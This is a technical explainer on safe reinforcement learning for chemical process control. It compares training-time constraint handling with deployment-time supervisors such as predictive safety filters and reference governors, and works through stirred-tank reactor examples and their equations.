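# Enforcing safety at deployment with a process model, or during training, in reinforcement learning for process control

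## Reinforcement learning on a process plant and the two points where safety can be enforced

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a control rule by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a score for what follows, and adjusts the rule to favour actions that score well. Process control keeps reactors, distillation columns and similar equipment at the right temperatures, pressures and compositions. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews two ways to use reinforcement learning in process control. The program can tune the settings of a conventional controller or operate the plant directly.

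A learned controller that operates a plant directly can damage equipment, spoil product or injure people if it breaks the plant's limits, according to *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of simulated plants for testing such controllers. An engineer can enforce the limits at two points. The controller can learn to respect them during training, or a separate component, the supervisor, can check each action once the controller is running and change the unsafe ones. The supervisor is also called a safety filter, a shield, a governor or run-time assurance. The choice between the two depends on how these controllers learn, and a chemical reactor illustrates most of the relevant facts.

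### A reactor as a learning problem

The usual test case is a continuously stirred tank reactor, a vessel with a stirrer, a steady inflow and outflow, and a coolant jacket. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, simulated a 100-litre reactor with 100 litres flowing through it every minute and a reaction that gives off heat. The reactor's *state*, meaning its condition at a given moment, consists of the reactant's concentration, between 0 and 1 mol/L, and the mixture's temperature. The controller's only *action*, which process engineers call the input, is to set the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 K. The mixture must stay between 345 and 355 K.

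The *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action. In current work it is mostly a neural network. For chemical processes, the network often outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, from which the program randomly draws the coolant setting. The program needs this randomness to test whether new settings work better than those it has already tried, a process called *exploration*.

The *reward* is the score for each step. Bo and colleagues' simplest version paid 10,000 points whenever the next state lay inside the reactor's safe set and deducted 1,000 otherwise. The safe set consists of the states from which some permitted sequence of coolant settings keeps the reactor within its limits for ever. (Other versions of their reward also paid for converting more of the reactant, which is closer to what a plant owner cares about.) Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest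 expected total,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_{t+1}\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one. Bo and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. They ran 10,000 episodes of 200 steps each, two million steps in all, and after every ten episodes the algorithm adjusted the network.

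### Why trial and error can break a temperature limit

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that a learner starting without a model of its surroundings has to try many unsafe behaviours to learn that they are unsafe.

Very little exploration is needed to overheat this reactor, because heat speeds up the reaction and the reaction produces heat. With Bo and colleagues' constants, the reaction rate roughly doubles between 345 and 355 K. Their equations have a steady state at 350 K, with half the feed converted and the coolant at 300 K. Suppose the policy starts there, chooses a new setting every six seconds, and while exploring happens to pick the warmest permitted coolant, 315 K, twice in a row. The mixture reaches 354.0 K after the first step and 361.3 K after the second, which is six degrees over its limit, even though both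 coolant settings were permitted.

Crossing the safe bounds does no harm in a simulator. On a real reactor, it can lead to tank failure or even an explosion, as *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) notes of a similar tank.

Learning makes violations rarer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that when soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, trains without a supervisor, the cumulative number of violations climbs and then levels off as the policy converges. But when Bo and colleagues tested twenty of their trained policies on 10,000 episodes each, the reactor still left the safe set in 8.42% of episodes on average, with 0.02% for the best policy and 13.90% for the worst. This is a stricter test than crossing 355 K, since a reactor can be outside the safe set and still, for the moment,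 within its limits. The spread concerns a process engineer as much as the average does, because all twenty policies came from the same training procedure.

### The linear process model

To catch a bad action before it reaches the plant, a supervisor needs a forecast of what the action will do. The simplest useful forecast is a linear process model:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + w(k).$$

Here $k$ counts time steps, $x$ is the state and $u$ is the action, both measured as deviations from a chosen operating point. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes from one step to the next when $u$ is zero, and $B$ describes how the action affects the next state. The remaining term $w$ contains disturbances, such as a warmer feed, and the error of the linear approximation.

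There are two places to get $A$ and $B$ from. If engineers know the plant's equations, they can linearise them. Each equation gives a rate of change, and the engineer takes its slope with respect to each variable at the operating point, much as one replaces a curve by its tangent, then converts the result from rates per minute into changes per time step. Bo and colleagues kept their nonlinear equations, but their constants are enough to show the outcome. At 350 K, with six-second steps and $x$ made up of concentration and temperature in that order,

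$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.78 & -0.0040 \\ 23.7 & 1.50 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.0004 \\ 0.26 \end{pmatrix}.$$

According to the bottom row, a mixture 1 K too warm now will be 1.5 K too warm in six seconds if the coolant temperature stays constant, and making the coolant 1 K colder lowers the mixture temperature by about 0.25 K. For the two exploratory steps above, the linear model predicts 353.9 K and then 359.6 K, while the full equations give 354.0 K and 361.3 K. The linear model is very accurate close to the operating point, but its error reaches 1.7 K after twelve seconds, so the argument has to account for model error.

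The other source is recorded data. Engineers log the inputs and measured states over some period and choose the $A$ and $B$ that best reproduce each next state from the one before, typically by minimising the sum of squared prediction errors. This gives an identified model and requires no knowledge of the chemistry. The inputs must vary, however, because logs from a month in which nobody adjusted the coolant contain almost no information about $B$. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, with systems such as data-centre cooling units in mind. They fitted a linearised model to past trajectories made up of arbitrary actions, and used it to correct a learning program's actions while it was learning.

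### Limits on inputs and limits on states

An input constraint is a limit on what the actuators can do, such as the coolant's temperature range, how far a valve can open, or how fast it can move. These constraints are easy to enforce because the controller sets the input directly and can check it before sending it, without a forecast. If the policy outputs 320 K and the upper limit is 315 K, the software sends 315 K. Bloor and colleagues mention this clipping in *PC-Gym*, along with the alternative of passing the network's output through a function that always stays within the range.

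A state constraint is a limit on the plant's condition, such as the 355 K ceiling on the mixture's temperature. Clipping does not help here because the controller sets only the coolant, while the mixture's temperature also depends on everything already going on in the tank. Waiting until the mixture is close to the ceiling before cooling it can fail too. Suppose the mixture is at 354.9 K and the coolant is immediately switched to its coldest setting, 285 K. If the reactant concentration is 0.5 mol/L, the temperature falls. At 0.6 mol/L there is more left to react, and the linear model predicts a temperature of 355.8 K six seconds later (the full equations give about 358 K). No permitted action at that point could have prevented this, so the controller needed to act earlier. Könighofer and colleagues make the general point that enforcement in physical systems has to plan far enough ahead,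 and that the time span needed may not be known.

Process engineers have used model predictive control for decades, and they compare other methods with it. At every time step, it uses a process model to compute the sequence of inputs that gives the best predicted performance over a fixed horizon while respecting the input and state constraints. It applies only the first input, then measures the plant again and repeats the calculation.

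Bo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has a computational advantage over model predictive control. For large plants, the repeated optimisation in model predictive control can become slow, whereas a trained policy needs only a quick evaluation at run time because most of the computation was done during training. However, *PC-Gym* reports that its learned policies control the process less well than nonlinear model predictive control that is given the simulator's own model.

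### Hard or statistical, in training or at deployment

"Safe" has several meanings in this literature, and papers that seem to disagree are often using different ones. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) separates these meanings by two criteria.

One distinction is how strictly the limits hold. Hard safety means that the plant satisfies its constraints at every time step. Statistical safety means that it satisfies them in expectation. The standard framework for constrained reinforcement learning provides this weaker kind by assigning a cost to each violation and requiring the expected total to stay under a budget. If the budget allows an average of one step above 355 K per episode, nineteen clean episodes followed by one with twenty consecutive steps above 355 K would meet it exactly. A variant,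 the chance constraint, caps the probability of a violation at each step. With six-second steps there are 14,400 decisions a day, so a cap of one in a thousand still permits about fourteen violations daily. That may be tolerable for a purity target, but not for a temperature at which the vessel fails.

The survey also distinguishes between limits that hold during training, while the program explores, and limits that hold at deployment, when the finished policy runs the plant. According to the survey, process applications typically require hard safety in both phases, while standard constrained methods mainly offer statistical safety for policies that have finished learning.

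The need for safety during training, however, depends on where the training happens. Bo and colleagues' two million steps would take about 139 days on a real reactor at six seconds a step. They used a model instead, citing the potentially disastrous consequences of failed process control as one reason. A policy can overheat a simulated tank repeatedly during training without causing physical harm. The survey's requirement applies fully when the policy explores on the plant itself, including during any later fine-tuning there.

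### Three ways to combine a policy with a supervisor

Whatever its internals, a supervisor takes the policy's proposed action, uses the process model to check where it leads, and if necessary substitutes a safe one, usually the closest it can find. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, lists three ways of fitting such a component into the life of a learned controller:

- A supervisor at deployment only. Engineers train the policy in the ordinary way, and the supervisor goes between policy and plant when the policy starts work. The attraction is modularity: as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out, a supervisor of this kind can accompany any policy without retraining it. Bista's reservation is that the policy may never internalise the limits.
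- A supervisor during training. Every exploratory action passes through it before execution, so the plant stays within its limits while the program learns, provided the supervisor itself is valid. The policy does not come out safe on its own account. The guarantee belongs to the corrected actions, so the supervisor has to stay on at deployment too.
- A policy trained to take account of the supervisor. The training signal includes information about the corrections, for instance a penalty that grows with the size of each one, so that the policy learns to propose actions that need no correcting.

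Supervising the training and training the policy to take account of the supervisor overlap more than the list suggests. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robotics paper, each policy trains and runs with the same supervisor. During training, the policy learns from the consequences of every intervention and comes to favour strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. The learning algorithm can also treat the supervisor as part of the environment, so that the policy observes only the results of its corrections, or as part of the policy, so that the algorithm computes gradients through the correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares these two approaches.

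## The case for enforcing safety at deployment

The simplest of these arrangements adds a supervisor only when the finished policy starts work. The case for it is spread over several literatures, on aircraft, on predictive control and on chemical plants. Put together, it has six premises:

1. A policy does harm only through the actions that the plant executes. A check on execution therefore covers any policy, including a retrained or faulty one.
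2. If the policy trains in a simulator, its violations there harm nothing.
3. Many plants already have a linearised or identified model, and known actuator limits, from earlier control work.
4. Many processes are slow enough for a computer to solve an optimisation problem at every control step.
5. When a limit changes, engineers change the supervisor and leave the policy alone.
6. Engineers can audit a small component built on a linear model. A neural network is much harder to audit.

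The conclusion is that engineers with a usable process model should put their safety effort into the supervisor and use training to improve performance. Each premise depends on something that its short statement leaves out.

### A check on actions, whatever the policy

A supervisor does not need information about how the policy chose an action. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, as it would have done if the pilot had been awake but confused.

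In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) give a mathematical safety guarantee that holds for an arbitrary policy, and they note that it extends to human inputs. In *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that because their supervisor sits after the controller, engineers can modify the controller, even by letting it learn online, without redesigning the supervisor.

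Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, instead assess the policy itself. They run a trained policy through simulated noise, delays and drift, estimate how often it would fail, and then deploy it, reject it, or leave the plant to a conventional controller. In their simulations, 4.4% of the policies they deployed were unsafe. Each assessment applies to only one policy, so a retrained policy must be tested again, and the method does not correct individual actions after a policy has passed. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) similarly criticizes cautious training on recorded data, which makes dangerous actions rarer but provides no way to correct them at deployment.

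The premise holds only if every action passes through the supervisor and the plant starts in a state from which safe operation is possible. The supervisor's limits must also cover every harm that matters. A supervisor that enforces only the reactor's 355 K limit will allow an action that keeps the mixture below that temperature but ruins the product.

The premise that policies are trained on simulators is easier to defend. According to *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), engineers typically train them this way for safety reasons. Under this argument, a policy trained on an inaccurate simulator may perform badly but does not make the plant unsafe, because the supervisor checks its actions before they reach the plant. The premise does not cover policies that are fine-tuned on the plant without the supervisor.

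### What the plant must already have

Model predictive control is the prevailing strategy for complex industrial processes, and a plant that runs it already has a dynamic model. Where no model exists, engineers can identify one. In *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022) identified a linear model of a simulated 320 MW nuclear reactor and used it to vet requested power changes before passing them to conventional controllers.

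However, *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) reports that many chemical processes run on manually written recipes and simple linear controllers. An engineer can tune a simple controller by trial, so such a plant may have no dynamic model. Even a good predictive-control model usually lacks the worst-case error bound that a supervisor needs. Predictive control can do without this bound in everyday operation because it uses fresh measurements to correct for model errors.

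The premise about time is easier to satisfy. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that, with a linear model and linear limits, a common type of supervisor solves a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. Fast standard solvers exist for this problem, and Jang and colleagues' two test processes leave plenty of time for it. Their papermaking simulation takes one control step a minute, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, takes one every three minutes. The stirred tank reactor's six-second steps are shorter, but still long for a problem with two states and one input. Even the slowest solution must finish within the step, and the supervisor needs a fallback for steps at which the solver finds no answer. A nonlinear model makes the problem considerably harder,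 which is one reason to prefer a linear one.

### Changing a limit and auditing the supervisor

If the owner of the stirred tank reactor lowers its temperature ceiling from 355 to 353 K, the owner has to retrain a policy that learned the old ceiling through its reward, and Bo and colleagues' training ran to two million steps. With a supervisor, the owner only has to change the limit. Dave and colleagues demonstrated this on their simulated reactor by changing the permitted temperatures in the secondary circuit. The supervisor enforced the new values during a 40% drop in power.

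Changing a limit takes some work. In Fang and colleagues' linear design, for example, engineers compute the safe set in advance from the limits, so they must recompute it for a new limit, and the new set may be empty or exclude the plant's present state. The policy also does not adapt to the new limit. A policy trained for 355 K will keep proposing actions suited to that temperature, and the supervisor will keep correcting them, which reduces performance by an amount that only experiments can establish.

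Hobbs and colleagues argue that a supervisor is generally easier to verify than a controller built for performance, because the verification can ignore the performance objectives. The verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. An auditor of the stirred tank reactor's supervisor would examine the six numbers in $A$ and $B$, the error bound, the limits, the fallback controller and the solver. A neural network has thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to a temperature limit. Schoellig and colleagues list "none" as the intrinsic guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a process model.

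But the audit must also cover the instruments. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that the supervisor observes the full state. In the reactor at 354.9 K, the coldest coolant could still prevent a violation at some concentrations but not others, so a supervisor with an inaccurate concentration reading can approve an action that it would have rejected with an accurate one.

### Control, supervision and the trip system

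Process engineers already separate control from protection. The control system keeps the plant productive, and a second system shuts the plant down if it gets into a dangerous condition. Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, writes in the essay *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that this separation rests on the assumption that every operator, controller and sensor can eventually be wrong. A supervisor applies the same separation inside the control system, where one component pursues performance and another enforces limits.

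Even a well-audited supervisor, at least in its usual form, cannot replace the protective layer in a process plant. That layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic unit and valves or switches. On the stirred tank reactor, it might cut off the feed whenever its own thermometer reads 358 K. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, grades their functions by how rarely they fail when needed. The second of its four grades requires fewer than one failure per hundred occasions. Under the same standard, engineers can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for protection provided by the ordinary control system.

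A supervisor normally shares its thermometer, computer and coolant valve with the policy it supervises. If the thermometer reads 5 K low, the policy's action and the supervisor's forecast are both wrong. If the valve sticks, the supervisor's correction never reaches the reactor. The supervisor also depends on a forecast, while the plant protection system that trips the reactor compares a measurement with a fixed threshold. Koelemij wants protective functions to be deterministic and independently validated, and wants no optimising software to be able to change trip settings or bypass a safeguard. Dave and colleagues' supervisor likewise works within the normal operating region and does not replace the plant protection system.

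What the supervisor can do is make trips rarer, which is worth having because each one stops production.

### Why not use model predictive control instead?

A plant with a dynamic model, known limits and enough time to solve an optimisation at every step can use model predictive control. If the model is good enough to guarantee safety, it is unclear why the plant should keep the learned policy.

An engineer who has built the supervisor has built most of a predictive controller. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's scheme, the supervisor looks for sequences of inputs that keep the plant within its limits and bring it to a region already known to be safe, and picks the one whose first input is closest to the policy's action. A predictive controller searches for the same kind of sequence but picks the one that costs least to run.

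Comparisons of the two methods also support the objection. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most authors report better performance from predictive control when the model is known. Predictive control's costs were lower by less than 4% in two comparisons and by 16% in another.

Bounding a plant's behaviour takes less knowledge than optimising it. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) write in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, "Stability can be derived using approximate models, but optimality requires accurate models."

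Suppose that, in the region where the supervisor keeps the stirred tank reactor, the linear model's temperature forecast for the next step is never wrong by more than 2.5 K. Any action with a forecast of 352.5 K or less then keeps the mixture at or below 355 K at that step, though later steps need their own checks. So even a mediocre model gives a sound bound. However, the forecasts for two coolant settings 2 K apart differ by about 0.5 K, a fifth of the possible error, so a controller that ranks settings by these forecasts may well choose the worse one.

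A learned policy can draw on information that the coarse model lacks. Wabersich and Zeilinger mention rewards that are available only through measurement, which they say predictive control could not maximise. A policy can also learn from a detailed simulator. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning* notes that predictive control struggles with complex dynamic models, so an engineer might train the policy on such a model and use a linear one for the supervisor. But the paper also says that detailed models are often too slow to generate the training data. This argument therefore applies only to models that are too slow to optimise over at every step but fast enough to simulate millions of steps.

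The reply fails when the coarse model is already good enough for optimisation. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, say that predictive control with an approximate or linearised model frequently performs well enough, and they offer a test to run before training any policy. They simulate two predictive controllers, one that assumes no disturbances and one that knows every disturbance in advance. Here the disturbances include the model's errors. If $c_{\text{nom}}$ is the ordinary controller's cost in a given run and $c_*$ the cost of the one with perfect knowledge, then the average of

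$$1 - \frac{c_*}{c_{\text{nom}}}$$

over many runs measures how much better knowledge could save. If the average is close to zero, learning has little to offer. If it is large, they test whether the model's errors follow a pattern or are mere noise, since no policy can learn to anticipate noise.

It also fails when the most profitable operating point lies on a limit. With Bo and colleagues' constants, a hotter reactor converts more of its feed. In steady operation it converts 59% at the 355 K limit, but the 2.5 K margin holds every policy under that supervisor to about 352.5 K, where the reactor converts 54%. The owner of such a plant would gain more from a better process model than from a better policy.

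Even where learning helps, it doesn't require a separate policy. Aswani and colleagues' scheme is a predictive controller with two models. It chooses inputs using a cost function evaluated on a model that improves with data, and checks those inputs against an approximate linear model with a fixed error bound. This separates safety from performance without a neural network choosing the inputs. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) instead uses the predictive controller itself as the policy and adjusts it with reinforcement learning.

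The best evidence for a learned policy comes from plants with poor models. Schulte and colleagues cite a study of a pendulum on a cart in which reinforcement learning outperformed predictive control once the model error passed a certain size. But the *Synthesis* survey points out that the studies claiming this advantage did not test robust controllers, which are designed to tolerate model error, so the policies may have been compared with a weak baseline.

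*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* recommends learning control directly from process data for poorly understood systems. For well-characterised ones, it recommends using reinforcement learning to choose the setpoints and leaving regulation to proven controllers. But engineers will find it hardest to establish an error bound for a poorly understood plant. The reply therefore applies to a middle range of plants, which engineers understand well enough to establish an error bound but not well enough to optimise. These sources do not establish how many plants fall in that range.

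### Performance and the error bound

Even for a plant in that range, the six premises do not establish that the supervised policy will run the plant well. A supervisor that only enforces limits would let a policy swing the reactor between 346 and 352 K all day, provided the plant could still be kept within its limits after each action. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (2024) adds a separate condition to make the plant settle. A supervisor can also interfere with a good policy. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, name model uncertainty and short planning horizons as the main sources of over-cautious interventions.

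The error bound is also unproved, and the whole guarantee depends on it. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make this kind of supervisor fail, and they add a recovery mechanism for such cases.

Aswani and colleagues observe that the model error always has some bound if it varies continuously and the states and inputs are limited. That bound can be too wide to be useful. For example, the stirred tank reactor's limits permit a temperature of 355 K, a concentration of 1 mol/L and a coolant temperature of 315 K. From these conditions, the linear model predicts 373 K after six seconds, but the full equations give more than 500 K because the reaction runs away. A bound wide enough to cover that error would rule out every action in every state, so engineers have to prove a smaller bound for a smaller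 region and show that the supervisor never lets the reactor leave that region.

Aswani and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from the errors that remain after engineers fit the model to data. Those data usually come from the plant under its old controller. The new policy is worth installing only if it runs the plant differently, so it may take the plant into states where nobody has measured the model's error.

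## How a model-based supervisor checks and corrects an action

The mechanism is easiest to follow when the process model has no error at all. Take a simplified reactor with one state and one input. The state $x$ is the mixture's temperature in kelvin above its operating point, and the input $u$ is the coolant's temperature in kelvin above its usual setting. The model is

$$x(k+1) = 1.1\,x(k) + 0.5\,u(k), \qquad |u| \le 2, \qquad |x| \le 12.$$

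The factor 1.1 represents a reaction that heats itself. With the coolant at its usual setting, a mixture 5 K too warm becomes 5.5 K too warm one step later. The coolant can be at most 2 K colder than usual, so full cooling lowers the next temperature by 1 K. With an inexact model, the supervisor would work in the same way but would need tighter limits.

### Why checking the next step is not enough

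The obvious supervisor predicts the next temperature and rejects any action that takes it above 12. Suppose the reactor is at 11. The usual coolant setting would bring it to 12.1, so the supervisor switches to full cooling. The predicted temperature is then $1.1 \times 11 - 1 = 11.1$, which is below the limit.

But the reactor has still warmed, from 11 to 11.1. If the cooling stays at its maximum, the next temperatures are 11.21, 11.33, 11.46, 11.61, 11.77, 11.95 and 12.14, so the reactor passes seven checks and breaks its limit at the eighth. An action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

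The supervisor therefore needs to know at which temperatures full cooling can at least hold the reactor steady. That requires

$$1.1\,x - 0.5 \cdot 2 \le x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \le \frac{0.5 \cdot 2}{0.1} = 10.$$

Above 10, the reactor's distance from 10 grows by 10% at every step, even under full cooling. From a start at 11, that distance is initially 1 and passes 2 at the eighth step. The cold side is symmetrical, so the safe set is $|x| \le 10$.

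The 12 K limit does not appear in this formula. Raising it to 15 K would delay the violation but would not make any more temperatures safe, because the limiting factor is cooling capacity. Using the last 2 K requires coolant that can go 2.4 K below its usual setting, whatever the policy.

The supervisor uses the safe set to replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose the reactor is at 9.5 and the policy proposes $u = +1$. The next temperature would be $10.45 + 0.5 = 10.95$, which is below 12 but outside the safe set. Solving $10.45 + 0.5u = 10$ gives the corrected action, $u = -0.9$. Colder coolant would also be safe, but it would be further from the policy's proposal.

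A process that settles by itself is much easier to supervise. If the model were $x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k) + 0.5\,u(k)$, a reactor that starts within $|x| \le 10$ would stay there even under permanent full heating, since $0.9 \times 10 + 1 = 10$. The only supervision needed would be software that clips the coolant setting to its limits. If the temperature limit were 8 instead of 12, the supervisor would sometimes have to step in, but checking one step ahead would be enough, because the reactor cools from 8 on its own. With several states, a one-step check may not be enough, because even a stable process can overshoot, for instance when unreacted material releases its heat later.

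### The predictive safety filter

We found this reactor's safe set with one line of algebra, but the safe set of a plant with twenty states is harder to compute. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* that computing the largest safe set is NP-hard in high dimensions, meaning no known method stays fast as the number of states grows.

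The predictive safety filter avoids this computation. Engineers supply only a small set of states that they can easily prove safe, called the terminal set. At every step, a computer plans a route into it. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) mentions the neighbourhood of a stable steady state as one choice of terminal set.

For the reactor, such a set comes from a simple fallback controller, $u = -0.4x$. With this controller, the model becomes $x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k)$, so the temperature always moves back towards the operating point. When $|x| \le 5$, the controller needs at most 2 K of heating or cooling. This range is the terminal set, because the fallback controller can keep the reactor within all its limits for ever from any point in it.

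At each step the filter receives the measured state $x_0$ and the policy's proposal $\hat u$, and looks for $N$ actions that solve

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - \hat u\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1} = 1.1\,x_i + 0.5\,u_i, \quad |u_i| \le 2, \quad |x_{i+1}| \le 12, \quad |x_N| \le 5$$

for $i = 0, \dots, N-1$. The number $N$ is the planning horizon. Only the first action appears in the objective. The remaining actions just have to exist, as proof that a way back is still open, and the reactor may never carry them out. As in model predictive control, the filter applies only $u_0$ and then repeats the calculation.

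#### The quadratic program

Solvers want this problem in a standard form. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, write it out. They use the model to express every future state through $x_0$ and the actions, which leaves only the list of actions, $y = (u_0, \dots, u_{N-1})$, as unknowns:

$$\min_y \; \tfrac12\, y^\top P y + q^\top y \quad\text{subject to}\quad H y + b \ge 0.$$

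$P$ and $q$ encode the squared distance from the proposal, plus a tiny weight on the later actions for numerical stability. Each row of $H$ and $b$ represents one limit at one step. Engineers compute $H$ once because it depends only on the model and the limits, while $b$ changes with the measured state.

With a horizon of two, the reactor's predictions are $x_1 = 1.1x_0 + 0.5u_0$ and $x_2 = 1.21x_0 + 0.55u_0 + 0.5u_1$. The two limits on the hot side become

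$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0 \\ -0.55 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u_0 \\ u_1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 12 - 1.1\,x_0 \\ 5 - 1.21\,x_0 \end{pmatrix} \ge 0,$$

and the cold side and the coolant's range add similar rows. Suppose the reactor is at 5.5 and the policy proposes +1. The second row then requires $0.55u_0 + 0.5u_1 \le -1.655$. Even with full cooling at the second step, $u_0$ can be at most −1.19, so the filter sends −1.19 to the coolant. The plan behind it is −1.19 followed by −2, which takes the reactor through 5.45 to exactly 5. A horizon of 20 gives 20 unknowns and 82 inequalities, still a small problem for a modern solver.

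#### Why a solution exists at the next step

A filter is of little use if it finds a safe action now but none a step later. *Recursive feasibility* rules this out by guaranteeing that if the program has a solution at one step, it has one at the next.

In the example, the reactor is now at 5.45. The unused part of the old plan, −2, takes it to 5. The fallback controller then applies $-0.4 \times 5 = -2$, which takes it to 4.5. The plan "−2, then −2" satisfies every constraint of the new program, so the program has at least one feasible solution. The same construction works for any horizon if the supervisor drops the action just taken, keeps the rest of the plan, and appends one action from the fallback controller.

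This argument holds for any action the policy proposes, because the proposed action appears only in the objective, not in the constraints. It assumes that the reactor reaches the state the model predicted and that the fallback controller keeps the reactor inside the terminal set.

Wabersich and Zeilinger also cover terminal sets that the plant may leave temporarily under the fallback controller, although that controller is safe. The program can then have no solution. Their algorithm stores the most recent successful plan, follows it to the end, and then uses the fallback controller until the program has a solution again. With an exact model, the stored plan would also keep the plant safe at a step where the solver doesn't finish in time.

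Without a terminal set, the filter looks much more permissive, but it can approve an action that leaves the program with no feasible solution at the next step. With a horizon of five and no terminal set, the filter accepts temperatures up to 11.24, because full cooling can hold the reactor below 12 for five steps from there. Suppose the reactor is at 11 and the policy proposes +1. The smallest correction that satisfies the program is −1.47, which takes the reactor to 11.37. From there, no sequence of permitted actions keeps it below 12 for another five steps.

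#### What the horizon costs

With the terminal set in place, the filter accepts only states from which full cooling can bring the reactor down to 5 within $N$ steps. The highest such temperature is

$$10 - \frac{5}{1.1^N},$$

which is 6.9 for a horizon of 5 and 9.26 for a horizon of 20. Without a terminal set, the corresponding figure is $10 + 2/1.1^N$. A longer horizon brings both closer to the true value of 10, but the filter with a terminal set approaches it from the safe side.

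A filter with a finite horizon restricts the policy more than the exact safe set does. At 9 K, if the policy proposes an action of +1, a supervisor with the exact safe set corrects it to +0.2. The filter with a horizon of 20 cuts it to −1.44, because the reactor must still be able to return to 5 K. If the policy kept asking for more heat, the reactor would eventually reach 10 K under the exact safe set, 9.18 K under a horizon of 20, and only 6.58 K under a horizon of 5.

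A larger terminal set has the same effect as a longer horizon, and the filter can enlarge the set using its own history. Every state for which the program once had a solution is proven safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger add these states, and everything between them, to the terminal set. Didier and colleagues do something similar with earlier backup plans. If the reactor has been at 6.5 with a valid plan, the set can grow to include 6.5, and a horizon of 5 then accepts temperatures up to 7.83 instead of 6.9. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's simulation of a mass on a damped spring, with a horizon of 10, the terminal set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

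### The reference governor

When the policy only chooses setpoints and leaves the valves to existing controllers, the supervisor can check the setpoints instead of the actions. The usual design is a reference governor, which Dave and colleagues used on a simulated nuclear reactor.

At each step the policy requests a setpoint $r$. The governor moves the setpoint actually in force, $v$, towards the request as far as is safe:

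$$v(k) = v(k-1) + \kappa\,\big(r - v(k-1)\big), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1.$$

The governor applies the requested setpoint if $\kappa = 1$ and keeps the old one if $\kappa = 0$. It always uses the largest admissible $\kappa$.

Engineers simulate the plant together with its existing controller to find which pairs of state and setpoint are admissible. A pair is admissible if the plant would stay within its limits with the setpoint held constant from then on. All such pairs form the maximal output admissible set. In principle the simulation runs forever, but Dave and colleagues stop it after a suitably long time.

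Suppose the simplified reactor has the existing controller $u = -0.4x + 0.2v$. The model becomes $x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k) + 0.1\,v$, and the temperature settles at $v$. The admissible pairs are those with

$$|v| \le 10 \quad\text{and}\quad |0.2\,v - 0.4\,x| \le 2.$$

Now suppose the reactor is at rest at 4 K and the policy requests 11 K. The request is below the 12 K limit, but holding the reactor at 11 K would require coolant 2.2 K colder than usual, which is not admissible. The largest admissible $\kappa$ is 6/7, so the supervisor moves the setpoint to 10 K. At the next step $\kappa$ is 0 and the setpoint stays at 10 K.

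The governor can also apply a request gradually without refusing it. If the reactor rests at −4 and the policy requests 9, an immediate change would require 3.4 K of heating. The governor instead raises the setpoint to 2, then 3.2, 4.5, 6.0 and 7.6, and reaches 9 at the sixth step.

Recursive feasibility holds because every pair in the admissible set stays in it as long as the setpoint remains constant, so $\kappa = 0$ is always available.

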